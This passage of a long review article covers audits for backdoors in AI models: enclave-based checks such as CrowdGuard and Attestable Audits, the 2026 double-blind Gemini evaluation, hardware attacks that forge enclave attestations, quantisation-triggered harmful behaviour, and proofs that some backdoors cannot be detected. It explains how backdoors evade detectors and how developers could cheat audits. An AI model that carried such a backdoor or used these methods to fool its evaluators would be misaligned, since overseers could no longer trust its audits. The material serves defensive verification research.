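3. The hardware signs an attestation document that contains the hashes and the public key.
4. The owner and the verifier each check the document.
5. The owner encrypts the model and sends it to the enclave. The verifier does the same with the test program and its data.
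6. The enclave decrypts everything and runs the test in a sandbox, so that malicious code in the model or the test can't interfere with the rest of the software.
7. The hardware signs a statement containing hashes of the model, the test and the result. The enclave publishes this in a public log and shuts down.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks for step 4. The signature must trace back to the manufacturer, the hashes must match the approved software, and the document must include a random number that the checking party has just chosen. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old attestation. The signed public key stops the machine's operator from forwarding a genuine attestation with the operator's own key and then reading whatever the parties send.

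A hash identifies a program but does not show what it does. The owner and the verifier can read the public part of the software, rebuild it and compare the hashes. But the test program may have to stay secret from the owner, and a malicious one could leak parts of the weights through its result, which the sandbox does not prevent. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, a regulator agrees to the test program beforehand, and the program can output only one aggregate result. A score from 0 to 100 with one decimal place has 1,001 possible values, so it can leak at most about 10 bits. A backdoor scan that returned a suspected trigger of 20 tokens could leak about 340 bits. Both are tiny compared with the 32 billion bits in a 4-bit model with eight billion parameters, but the owner would still want to limit how often the verifier can repeat the test.

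### CrowdGuard: clients inspect one another's models

*CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022) proposed an early system that uses enclaves to detect backdoors in federated learning. Clients test one another's models on their own private data, whereas FLAME can only compare clients' updates with one another. CrowdGuard runs these tests in enclaves on the clients' machines to stop clients from inferring one another's training data from the models. The server's software also runs in an enclave.

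The enclaves attest to one another before training starts. In each round, clients send their encrypted models to the server's enclave, which forwards all of them to every client's enclave. Each client's enclave runs the models on local data and votes on which to accept. The server's enclave combines the votes, discards the rejected models and averages the rest. Like FLAME, the design assumes that attackers may know the defence but control fewer than half of the clients. It also assumes that the server operator may be malicious, which FLAME does not.

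CrowdGuard examines the outputs of a model's hidden layers as well as the final one. The reasoning is that an attacker cannot add a backdoor without changing how at least some neurons respond to ordinary inputs. For each image and layer, the client's enclave measures the distance d between the layer's output in the model under inspection and its output in the current shared model. It divides this by the same distance for the client's own model, which an honest client knows to be clean. The score is

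sign(r − 1) · (r − 1)², where r = d / d_own.

The score is 0.01 if d is 10% larger than d_own, and 1 if d is twice as large as d_own. Squaring makes large deviations stand out from the small ones that honest training produces. The enclave averages the scores over images of the same class and does the calculation with two kinds of distance, one of which depends only on direction.

The enclave then uses principal component analysis to reduce each model's scores to a single number that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. If no model has a backdoor, these numbers should spread about equally far above and below their median. Three statistical tests compare the mean, variance and overall distribution of the two sides, and two further rules check for outliers. If any of these checks finds an anomaly, the enclave splits the models into two clusters, rejects the smaller one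 and tests the remaining models again. Repeating the process helps when attackers plant several different backdoors, because the backdoored models may not all fall into one cluster.

Each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm. The three tests are each run on two kinds of distance, so up to about 6% of inspections could raise a false alarm, before counting the outlier rules. The server therefore has to allow for mistakes by honest clients as well as lies by malicious ones.

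An enclave stops a malicious client from changing the inspection program, but the client can still feed the program doctored data to get the vote it wants. Suppose 9 of 20 clients are malicious and vote to accept everything. A simple majority needs 11 votes to reject a model, so all 11 honest clients would have to spot every backdoor. CrowdGuard instead sorts the clients' complete lists of votes into two clusters, keeps the larger cluster, and adopts the most common list in it. In one test, two honest clients each missed a different backdoored model. A simple majority caught seven of the nine backdoored models, while CrowdGuard caught all nine. Adopting the most common list without clustering caught none, probably because the nine correct lists tied with the nine malicious ones.

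### Perfect scores, with reservations

The main experiment used CIFAR-10 photographs and 20 clients. Nine of the clients were malicious and planted a backdoor triggered by cars in front of a striped background. Without a defence, backdoor accuracy was 80%. Adding noise, as in differential privacy, left it at 80% and reduced main accuracy from about 62% to 51%. Taking the median of each weight stopped the backdoor, but main accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. CrowdGuard reduced backdoor accuracy to zero and kept main accuracy at 62%.

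Rieger and colleagues varied the type of trigger, the amount of poisoned data and the overlap between clients' data, and raised the number of malicious clients to 49 out of 100. CrowdGuard classified every model correctly except in the first round of training from random weights, when it accepted every model. This did no harm because the backdoor did not take hold so early, and CrowdGuard detected the attackers in the next round.

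Such perfect scores call for some caution. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026), which examines defences for federated intrusion detection, argues that flawed tests often make defences look more robust than they are. The flaws it lists include reporting results from a single run, using attackers who do not really adapt to the defence, and giving filters the exact trigger in advance. CrowdGuard does not need the trigger, and Rieger and colleagues tested it against adaptive attackers. One of these first trained a clean model, then tried to make the backdoored model's hidden layers match those of the clean one. CrowdGuard caught this attacker more easily than one who kept the weights close to the shared model.

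However, the default experiment gave each client images from a single class, so an attacker had little idea how a model would behave on other clients' images. An attacker whose data resembled the other clients' might better imitate a clean model. The comparison with other defences also omits FLAME, although Rieger and colleagues say its outlier detection fails when clients' data differ. The experiments predate EDBA, the attack that later defeated FLAME without enlarging its updates.

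### What CrowdGuard costs and whom it protects

Inspecting 20 models took 29.5 seconds in an Intel SGX enclave, including 0.1 seconds for attestation. The same work took 18.1 seconds outside the enclave and 12.8 seconds with a GPU. If the time grows in proportion to the number of models, inspecting 50 in the enclave would take a little over a minute, while two-server FLAME needed 13 minutes for a round with 50 clients on CIFAR-10.

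Traffic is a bigger concern, because every client has to receive every model. With 100 clients and a classifier the size of FLAME's (about 11 MB), each client would download about 1.1 GB per round. That is manageable for hospitals or companies but not for phones. Many phones have enclaves, but phone manufacturers restrict who can use them. Having only some clients inspect models would reduce traffic, but attackers might then be a majority of the inspectors.

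The enclaves hide each client's model from the other clients and from the server's operator, who sees only the average. Each client's data stays on that client's machine. Clients check the server's code through attestation, so the operator cannot plant a backdoor while averaging, as FLAME's server A could. The averaged model may still reveal something about the training data, a problem Rieger and colleagues leave aside.

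Rieger and colleagues also leave aside side channels, through which an attacker infers secrets from, for example, a program's memory use. They argue that existing attacks extract less than 100 bytes per second, a negligible amount next to the size of a model. At that rate, copying an 11 MB model would take about 30 hours. But stealing a 32-byte encryption key would take a third of a second, and the attacker could then use it to read the models in transit. They mention this possibility and rely on other researchers' defences against it.

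### Attestable Audits: from a test result to the model people use

Schnabl and colleagues use enclaves to test finished models. Their design lets an auditor and a model provider who distrust each other run a test on a cloud company's machines. It should keep the weights and test data secret, identify the exact model and audit version the enclave ran, and let outsiders rebuild the software. Users should be able to verify that their answers come from the audited model, and nothing from one user's session should remain for the next user. The design must withstand attackers who tamper with network traffic, or who control the machine and can copy its memory.

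The system has three protocols. In the first, *prepare*, the provider sends the full model M to an enclave, which makes a smaller version M_q and signs a statement that M_q came from M. The second, *audit*, follows the steps listed above. In the third, *inference*, an enclave looks up the published audit, compares the hash in it with that of the loaded model, and shuts down if they differ. If they match, the user sends an encrypted prompt and receives the answer with a signed statement linking the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

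A customer who checks the signed statements would notice if the provider had switched models after the audit. SecureCROWN cannot detect such a switch. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that a customer could still try to copy the model by sending it many prompts.

The published pseudocode contains two mistakes. First, the hardware signs only hashes of the model and the audit, while in the text it also signs a hash of the result. The enclave publishes the result separately, so someone could attach a false result to a genuine signature. Bicakci's later design, which adapts the idea to scoring grant applications, includes the output in the signed record. Second, the prepare protocol encrypts M_q with the encrypted key instead of the key itself, so anyone who had intercepted the provider's message could decrypt M_q.

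The prototype's hardware security also depends fairly heavily on one company, because AWS both designs the enclaves and operates the machines. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that a reader can choose which attestation to believe. This would make the result harder to fake, but it would also make the model and the test easier to steal, because breaking any one enclave would expose them.

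### What the prototype cost

The prototype ran Meta's open language model Llama-3.1-8B with its weights rounded to 4 bits. The researchers gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic replies. They also ran the benchmarks without an enclave, on CPUs and on an Nvidia L40S GPU. The GPU runs used a 16-bit version of the model.

| Hardware | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on knowledge questions |
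|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 CPU cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 CPU cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 CPU cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, L40S GPU | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave costs about 48 times as much as GPU inference ($5.80 against $0.12), based on the paper's figures. The paper gives a factor of 21.7 in its conclusion, but that compares the ordinary 4-core CPU with the GPU, so it leaves out the enclave's extra cost.

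Most of the difference comes from using a CPU. The enclave was only 10% slower than the same number of ordinary cores. It doubled the hourly price because AWS requires a larger machine, part of which has to stay outside the enclave.

A backdoor scan needs many more tokens than a short benchmark. Ten million tokens would give the BAIT detector about 78 tokens for each entry in Llama's vocabulary. At the prototype's speed, this scan would take about 63 days and cost $580, compared with about 14 hours and $12 on the unprotected GPU. These are rough estimates, because a model can often read a prompt faster than it can write an answer. The verifier could divide the scan among 63 enclaves and finish in a day for about the same price.

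Protected GPUs have since made the CPU figures out of date. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that protection reduced throughput by 11.5% to 20.2% when many requests ran at once. A 20% reduction in throughput on the L40S would lengthen the scan to about 17 hours and raise the cost to $15. Schnabl and colleagues noted that protected GPUs could not yet be used together to run a larger model. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), however, describes protection that covers the links between GPUs.

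### Which backdoor checks could replace the benchmark

The audit protocol can run any program that fits in the enclave, although Schnabl and colleagues tested it with benchmarks rather than backdoor detectors. BAIT would need few changes to run there. Comparing the weights with those of a public base model would be even faster, but it would work poorly on a 4-bit copy, because the rounding errors could be larger than the changes made by fine-tuning.

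Trigger inversion would be more practical on a protected GPU, as would the method of Haselhorst and colleagues, which trains a clean model to imitate the suspect. Checks of the training data are harder to do this way. The provider could load a dataset into the enclave, but a hash of that dataset does not show that the model was trained on it. To prove that, the provider would also have to run the training in an enclave or use a cryptographic proof, as ZkAudit does.

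Some detectors could run inside the inference protocol and check for triggers while the model is in use. STRIP, for example, blends each incoming image with other images and measures how much the model's predictions change. If they barely change, the image may contain a trigger strong enough to override the rest of the blended content. Testing these blends would make each answer slower, but the provider would not have to see the user's image.

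### Why a check on a rounded copy can give the wrong answer

Rounding a model's weights, or quantisation, makes the model smaller and cheaper to run. A simple 4-bit scheme replaces each weight w with

Q(w) = s · round(w/s), where s is the largest weight's size divided by 7.

If the largest weight is 0.7, then s is 0.1, and every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. The prepare protocol can prove that an enclave produced M_q from M by a particular method. Schnabl and colleagues treat an audit of M_q as a valid approximation of an audit of M. This is often reasonable for ordinary benchmarks, but it can fail for backdoors in two ways.

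The copy may keep the backdoor but make it harder to find. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, planted a white square as a trigger in two small image classifiers and ran five detectors on them. After rounding to 8 bits, the backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time, and all five detectors missed it. Four of them had also missed it before rounding, so the result is evidence only about the fifth, Neural Cleanse, which uses trigger inversion. On the original CIFAR-10 model, Neural Cleanse found an unusually small trigger for the attacker's target class (size 215.6, against a median of 282.1). On the 8-bit model, it found a trigger of size 27.9 for every class, so the target class no longer stood out.

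Such identical values suggest that the search received no useful gradients from the 8-bit model. This may be due to the software as much as the rounding, because programs for running 8-bit models often do not compute gradients at all. For their 4-bit tests, Pandey and Ye first converted the rounded weights back to ordinary numbers. Neural Cleanse still found the backdoor in the traffic-sign model but failed on the CIFAR-10 model, where the rounding had also reduced ordinary accuracy from 91% to 53%. A verifier with an enclave could convert the weights the same way.

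Rounding can also activate bad behaviour that the original model does not show. An attacker can move each weight within its rounding interval, which can change the original model's behaviour without changing the rounded copy. In *ReQOR*'s tests (Seo, Park and Park, 2026), one manipulated version of Llama-3.2-3B complied with none of the harmful requests at full precision and with 86% of them after rounding. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) showed that such attacks also work on GGUF, the family of formats used by llama.cpp, which runs the model in Schnabl and colleagues' prototype.

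These language-model attacks need no trigger in the prompt, so ordinary tests of the rounded copy may expose them. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (Yang, Tsai and Yu, 2026) describes a version that is harder to find because the bad behaviour requires both the rounding and a trigger. A check of the full-precision model would miss both kinds.

A dishonest provider should also be able to do the reverse, although none of these papers tests it. The provider could start with a clean rounded model and adjust the full-precision weights, within their rounding intervals, to add a backdoor. An audit of M_q would correctly find nothing, and the signed statement from the prepare protocol would wrongly reassure people who use M. The quantisation program could also be attacked. Yang and colleagues cite attacks that alter the source code of such programs to insert a backdoor. Attestation would identify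 the altered program by its hash, but someone would still have to notice the malicious code before approving it.

The most reliable solution is to audit the exact version that people will use. The inference protocol already supports this because the provider can offer M_q itself to users. If the provider offers both versions, the auditor should check both.

Repairs for rounded models are less useful in an audit. ReQOR adds small correction matrices that bring the rounded model's computations closer to the original's. In the Llama example, these corrections reduced compliance with harmful requests from 86% to zero. ReQOR's compact form uses about 3.2% more memory. Yang and colleagues instead shift the original weights in the opposite direction to the rounding error, then round them again. Both methods assume that the full-precision model is clean, which a backdoor check is supposed to establish.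 The repaired model also has a different hash, so it needs its own audit.

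## The 2026 double-blind test of a Gemini model, and attacks on secure hardware

Schnabl and colleagues tested their protocol on a public model with public benchmarks, so neither side had a secret to protect. On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial in which both sides had secrets. Two outside evaluators had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a proprietary model, in an enclave on Google's cloud. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) report in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the evaluators' prompts. They call the model "frontier class", although it was small and more than a year old by then.

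One evaluator, the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), used prompts from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The other evaluator, the Singapore AI Safety Institute, used its own unreleased prompts to look for content that would be harmful in Singapore.

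The aim was to show that such a test is possible. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the method but gives no scores. The evaluators ran benchmarks, not a backdoor scan. They sent prompts and judged the replies, so a backdoored model would have passed unless a prompt happened to contain its trigger.

### How the two sides ran the test

The evaluators and Google used PySyft, a program from the non-profit OpenMined that lets organisations run computations on data they do not want to share.

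1. The model's owner and the evaluator agree to run a test and gather what they need for it.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
3. Each side requests an attestation from the enclave and checks it.
4. If the two sides' programs have to fit together closely, each can upload a mock version of its secret, such as a fake model, for the other to write code against. If the model has a standard interface, the owner can simply say which one.
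5. Each side uploads its real code and its secret.
6. Each side reviews the other's code. Nothing runs until both have approved.
7. The enclave runs the code and sends the result to whichever party or parties they agreed on.

In the pilot, Google's own server software ran the model inside the enclave and received the prompts through a local connection. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the responses, which its staff graded. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

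The machine had one Nvidia H100 GPU with 80 GB of memory and an Intel processor with TDX, a technology that turns a whole virtual machine into an enclave. These specifications alone give a clue to the size of the Gemini model. If all its weights fitted in the GPU's memory at 16 bits each, it has fewer than 40 billion parameters.

Step 6 is difficult when the code is also a secret. Google's code, for example, could show a competitor how Gemini works. Trask and colleagues therefore let each side black out parts of its code, provided the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list. Even a secret model consists of ordinary operations, such as adding and multiplying arrays of numbers. These operations are available in public software libraries and cannot send anything over a network. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden code uses only the listed functions. The evaluator then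 knows, without learning how the model works, that the code cannot send the prompts out of the enclave.

### What AVERI had to take on trust

This solution did not fully work for Gemini. Rebuilding the model from open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI knowingly accepted running some Google code that it could not inspect or restrict to the agreed functions. This is a serious gap, because a model's code has to handle the prompts in readable form. AVERI had to rely on the rest of the enclave's software to stop the hidden code from sending the prompts out.

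Google supplied much of that software too. The source code of its enclave operating system is public, and Google publishes the hashes of genuine copies. But outsiders cannot rebuild an identical copy to check those hashes, because each build includes private signing keys. In Trask and colleagues' general design, each side verifies the hardware maker's signature for itself, but in the pilot, Google's services signed and verified the attestation report.

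In a backdoor check, a dishonest owner could also use the hidden code to remove triggers from prompts before they reach the model, or to send suspicious prompts to a clean model. The workflow has no step to show that the tested weights are the ones Google's customers use. Schnabl and colleagues' inference protocol was designed to show this. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting on AI verification, proving which version of a model is running is feasible with current methods, and Anthropic has promised a prototype.

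### The 2024 trial, and what an enclave costs

The pilot followed a smaller 2024 trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. In that trial, described in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues used public stand-ins for the secrets, so a leak would have harmed nobody.

| | 2024 trial | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, a public model | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
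| Test data | Five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset | Unreleased prompts from MLCommons and Singapore |
| Cloud company | Microsoft | Google |
| Hardware | AMD processor, Nvidia H100 | Intel processor, Nvidia H100 |
| Code the evaluator could inspect | All of it, including the model's architecture | Not all of it |

The 2024 trial took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the data, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The participants spent the rest preparing and approving a test on five rows of data. In 2026, Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review still caused more delay than the computing. A backdoor detector is more complicated than a benchmark, so reviewing its code would probably take longer.

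Both teams put the overhead of a GPU enclave at under 5%, but neither measured it. The 2026 team took its figure from a 2023 Nvidia blog post. The H100 benchmark mentioned in the previous section, which used the same combination of hardware as the Gemini pilot, measured a loss of 11.5% to 20.2%. Even a loss that large would rarely be a reason to avoid enclaves.

The US government has also begun to work on such tests. On March 27, 2026, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announced a research agreement between OpenMined and CAISI, the AI centre at NIST, the US standards agency. The two organisations plan to use PySyft to study evaluations in which the model, the data or the benchmark has to stay confidential, and NIST expects the findings to inform voluntary standards. The announcement doesn't name a model or give a timetable. CAISI has since changed its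 name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

### What a backdoor scan would add

Running BAIT, the detector that looks for planted sentences, would require only modest changes to the pilot's set-up. Google's server would have to give the evaluator's program the probability of each possible next token as well as the text. Developers often withhold these probabilities to protect details of the architecture, but in an enclave the program could use them and release only a verdict.

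To use a detector that studies activations, the evaluator would have to write code that reads values inside the model, which normally requires knowing how its layers fit together. Trask and colleagues hope to use software that lets an evaluator request these values without seeing the architecture, but they list this as future work. Trigger inversion also needs gradients, which take extra memory and which a server built to answer prompts does not usually compute. Comparing weights would be even harder for Gemini because it has no public base model. Google could supply an earlier version, but it might contain the same backdoor.

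Giving the evaluator's program access to the weights would also let it leak them through its results. The pilot avoided this risk because AVERI's program only exchanged text with Google's server, so Google could let AVERI keep the full responses, much as an ordinary customer would. Restricting a program that reads the weights to harmless functions would not prevent a leak, because a program that can only add numbers can still output a weight. The owner would have to either limit the output to something very short, such as a yes or no, or inspect the program. The evaluator could accept an inspection more easily if only the test inputs were secret.

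Model size is another obstacle. Flash-Lite ran on one GPU, but the AViD summary says that the most powerful models have weights of several terabytes and that current enclaves are generally impractical for them. Holding two terabytes of weights would alone take 25 H100s. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that the H100 can encrypt its traffic with the main processor, but a group of GPUs also needs encryption on the links between them. Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs can protect those links, but Trask and colleagues warned in 2024 that the timing of messages between GPUs could still reveal something about the model.

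### The case for hiding the test, and a cost of doing so

Developers can train on test questions without meaning to. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of the 31 models it examined. Another study they cite found that leaks inflate scores more when more questions leak and when the model is larger. A developer who sincerely promises not to keep an evaluator's prompts may still keep them because of a logging mistake.

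Bucknall and colleagues add that an AI developer could cheat on a test more easily than Volkswagen did. Volkswagen needed software that could recognise an emissions test, because the cars belonged to other people. An AI developer usually knows when an evaluation is happening and controls the system throughout.

Most outside evaluations are voluntary, so developers can refuse to take part if they dislike an evaluator's terms. Evaluators therefore tend to accept limited access and little privacy. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly written law could reverse this imbalance in bargaining power by forcing developers to hand over models without adequate security. A method that protects both sides would make deeper access easier to agree on, whether or not the law requires it.

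But hiding the test also makes mistakes harder to contest. If AVERI's staff had marked a harmless answer as dangerous, Google could not have pointed out the error, because it had neither the question nor the answer. This would matter more in a backdoor check. Reese and colleagues found accidental shortcuts, called natural trojans, in clean models, and a detector may mistake one for sabotage. The owner needs to know the suspected trigger to challenge that verdict or to repair a real backdoor, but limiting the output to a yes or no to protect the weights would also hide the trigger from the owner.

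Bucknall and colleagues suggest accrediting evaluators and allowing more openness when the subject is less sensitive. Accreditation should reduce the number of mistakes, but it would not settle a dispute about a particular result.

An appeal process could do that. The enclave could encrypt a full record of the test and publish its hash, so that nobody could later alter the record undetected. If the owner disputed the verdict, an arbiter chosen in advance could open the record and check it. Bucknall and colleagues consider having a trusted intermediary observe the whole evaluation, but an arbiter would need to see only disputed cases. The evaluator could also show the owner the disputed prompts and stop using them in future tests. The pilot's published workflow included none of this, and an appeal process would be worth adding before anyone uses such a test to keep a model off the market.

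### Attacks on Intel, AMD and Nvidia enclaves

The privacy of both sides depends on hardware whose protections researchers have repeatedly broken. Two attacks from 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, required someone to install a small device in the server. According to Intel, both could expose data protected by SGX, an older Intel enclave technology, including the keys that sign attestations. Anyone with such a key can forge an attestation. Both attacks worked only on servers with DDR4 memory, an older type.

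*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), published in October 2025, extended the threat to servers with the newer DDR5 memory. The attack required physical access to the server and control of its operating system. The equipment cost less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of such an attack at about $170,000. The researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines, which allowed them to sign false reports for both SGX and TDX. They also extracted signing keys from a program running inside an enclave on AMD's newest server processors.

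The researchers did not extract secrets from an Nvidia GPU, but the security of a GPU enclave also depends on the CPU it works with. With Intel's attestation broken, they passed Nvidia's attestation check while running software, including an interface for a language model, without any protection.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack that uses $159 worth of parts. The attacker needs one brief visit to install the device and can do everything else through software. On Intel TDX, the researchers could read the memory of a protected virtual machine and make a machine running malicious software pass attestation as a trusted one. A stronger TDX security setting would stop the attacker from reading another customer's machine this way, but not the false attestations. The effect on AMD was more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses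 Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) says that the research does not change the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue mitigations for TEE.fail, and both also called DDRop out of scope. A simple software patch cannot fix the weakness, which lies in how the processors protect memory, so servers already in use will probably remain vulnerable to anyone who can open them.

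Other attacks need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack that extracts the root secret behind the attestation key of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes another, in which whoever controls the host's software can read and change an AMD enclave's memory or forge its attestation. The "out of scope" argument does not cover these attacks, because AMD designed its enclaves to protect virtual machines from the host's software. The Gemini pilot used an Intel processor, so these attacks do not apply to it, but the 2024 trial used an AMD enclave.

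The way users connect to an enclave may also have a weakness. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden. The researchers found that an attacker can divert a connection, so that a user checks a genuine enclave but sends data to a compromised machine. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others. PySyft's workflow also ties the attestation to the connection, by including the enclave's public key in the attestation, so its users have reason to check whether the same attack works there.

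### When the model's owner also runs the machine

If physical attacks are out of scope, users have to trust whoever guards the server. This is often reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that an attacker has to install a device on the machine itself, which is harder in a well-guarded data centre. Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that enclaves are useful because they separate the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and from the person whose data is on it.

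In the Gemini pilot, Google ran the chip and owned the model under test. Trask and colleagues say that an enclave is trustworthy unless the cloud company and the hardware maker work together against the user. TEE.fail and DDRop show that the cloud company may not need the hardware maker's help to break an enclave. Google's weights were fairly safe because the evaluators never went near the machine, but the evaluators' prompts were in a building that Google controlled.

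A dishonest owner with physical access could read the prompts and train the next model on them. False attestation is more dangerous for a backdoor check, because the owner could test a clean model on an unprotected machine, or make up the result, and still send the evaluator a valid-looking attestation for the right software.

There is no sign that Google did anything like this. Cheating would require help from staff with access to the servers, and getting caught would damage Google's business of selling this kind of protection to other companies. The risk is greater with a small developer that runs its own servers, where one technician might be enough. De Meulemeester and colleagues also list legally compelled access among the ways an attacker could reach a machine. This could matter to a government institute that tests a foreign company's model in that company's country.

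The simplest improvement is to use a cloud company with no stake in the result. The 2024 trial ran on Microsoft's cloud, which belonged to neither Anthropic nor the UK institute. But an outside host for Google might be a competitor, and Google would then have to trust that competitor's staff with Gemini's weights.

Chuang and colleagues recommend accepting attestations only from specific processors known to be in secure places. This helps against outsiders, but not against an owner who controls the secure place. The AViD summary suggests enclosures that prevent tampering or at least record it. An evaluator could inspect the server, seal it before the test and check the seal afterwards, which would make it much harder to install a device like DDRop's unnoticed. But someone would have to visit the data centre, which remote attestation was meant to avoid.

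## Backdoors that inspection cannot find, and checks on training instead

An inspection can fail even on secure hardware with the right model loaded, because no practical test could find the backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that attackers can plant such backdoors in some kinds of model. They give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company delivers an accurate model, then secretly sells applicants a "profile-cleaning" service, which changes a few details in an application so that the model approves it.

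### What the 2022 theorems cover

Suppose an honest training algorithm produces a classifier h, which answers 1 or −1. The attacker's algorithm produces another classifier, h̃, along with a secret key. With the key, the attacker can turn any input into a very similar one that gets the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test T,

|Pr[T(h̃) = "backdoored"] − Pr[T(h) = "backdoored"]| ≈ 0.

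A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The definition therefore includes detectors that nobody has invented yet.

If the verifier can only send queries, an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in any classifier. Without the attacker's key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree, and seeing some triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. But a verifier with the weights could find this backdoor. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that the part of the network that checks the signature is easy to spot in the weights.

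A second theorem covers verifiers who have the architecture, the weights, the training data and the random numbers that the trainer claims to have used. As *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) notes, this guarantee is strictly stronger than one against verifiers limited to queries, because a verifier with the weights can also run any test that needs only queries. But the theorem applies to just two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of random ReLU neurons. In both, the attacker runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

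For random Fourier features, the proof assumes that certain problems about high-dimensional lattices are hard, as does much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. For the ReLU networks, it assumes that sparse PCA is hard. This is the problem of telling whether random points come from

N(0, I) or N(0, I + θvvᵀ),

where v is an unknown direction with few non-zero entries. In other words, the verifier would have to notice that a cloud of points is slightly stretched in one hidden direction.

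Later papers have found weaknesses in both constructions. Eggen and colleagues note that in the ReLU case, a test's advantage over guessing shrinks as the network grows, but too slowly to be negligible by cryptographic standards. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that with random Fourier features, an outsider can efficiently find misleading inputs at least as strong as those the key provides, so the key gives its owner no special power even though the backdoor is undetectable.

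### Two theorems about deep networks

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) extended the sparse PCA result to already trained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. They proved that telling the backdoored model apart from a clean copy with a little random noise added is at least as hard as sparse PCA, even for a verifier who has all the weights. The theorem requires the network to end in fully connected layers with ReLU neurons between them.

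In tests on CIFAR-10 photographs, backdoor accuracy was between 93.5% and 99.6%, and accuracy on clean images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 points. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, three detectors based on trigger inversion did little better than random guessing, with an average advantage of 0.12 over a baseline of 0. A customer who knew what accuracy to expect might still notice a drop of 8 points.

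Eggen and colleagues object to the comparison with a noisy copy because ordinary training does not produce such models. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector has to accept the noisy copy because it gives the same answers as the original. That is reasonable for a detector, but a verifier could be stricter and refuse any model with unexplained noise in its last layers, since the theorem does not rule out detecting the noise itself.

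Eggen and colleagues avoid the noise by strengthening a direction that the network already uses to tell two classes apart. Their backdoors in a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer survived five standard defences, but their claim that the backdoors are undetectable is only a conjecture.

Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger theorem about a narrower class. The network can have any number of layers, under three conditions:

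- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n inputs into m numbers.
- The remaining layers never stretch or shrink the difference between two inputs too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range.

For any honest way of training such a network, there is a backdoored version whose results differ from the honest ones by at most about √(m/n) in total variation distance, ignoring logarithmic factors. Even with unlimited computing power, a test's detection rate can exceed its false alarm rate by no more than this distance. If the first layer compresses n = 10,000 inputs into m = 100 numbers, the distance is at most roughly 0.1, so a test that wrongly flags 1% of honest models could catch at most about 11% of the backdoored ones.

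The key to this theorem's unusual backdoor is a change z that the attacker can add to any input x with almost no effect on the model's output, so that M(x + z) ≈ M(x). The attacker can use it to make two very different inputs produce nearly the same output, but not to choose that output. Under standard assumptions about lattices, nobody without the key can efficiently find a pair of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close.

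Unlimited computing power would not reveal who planted a backdoor, because honestly trained models of this type also contain such changes z, and the only difference is that the attacker knows one.

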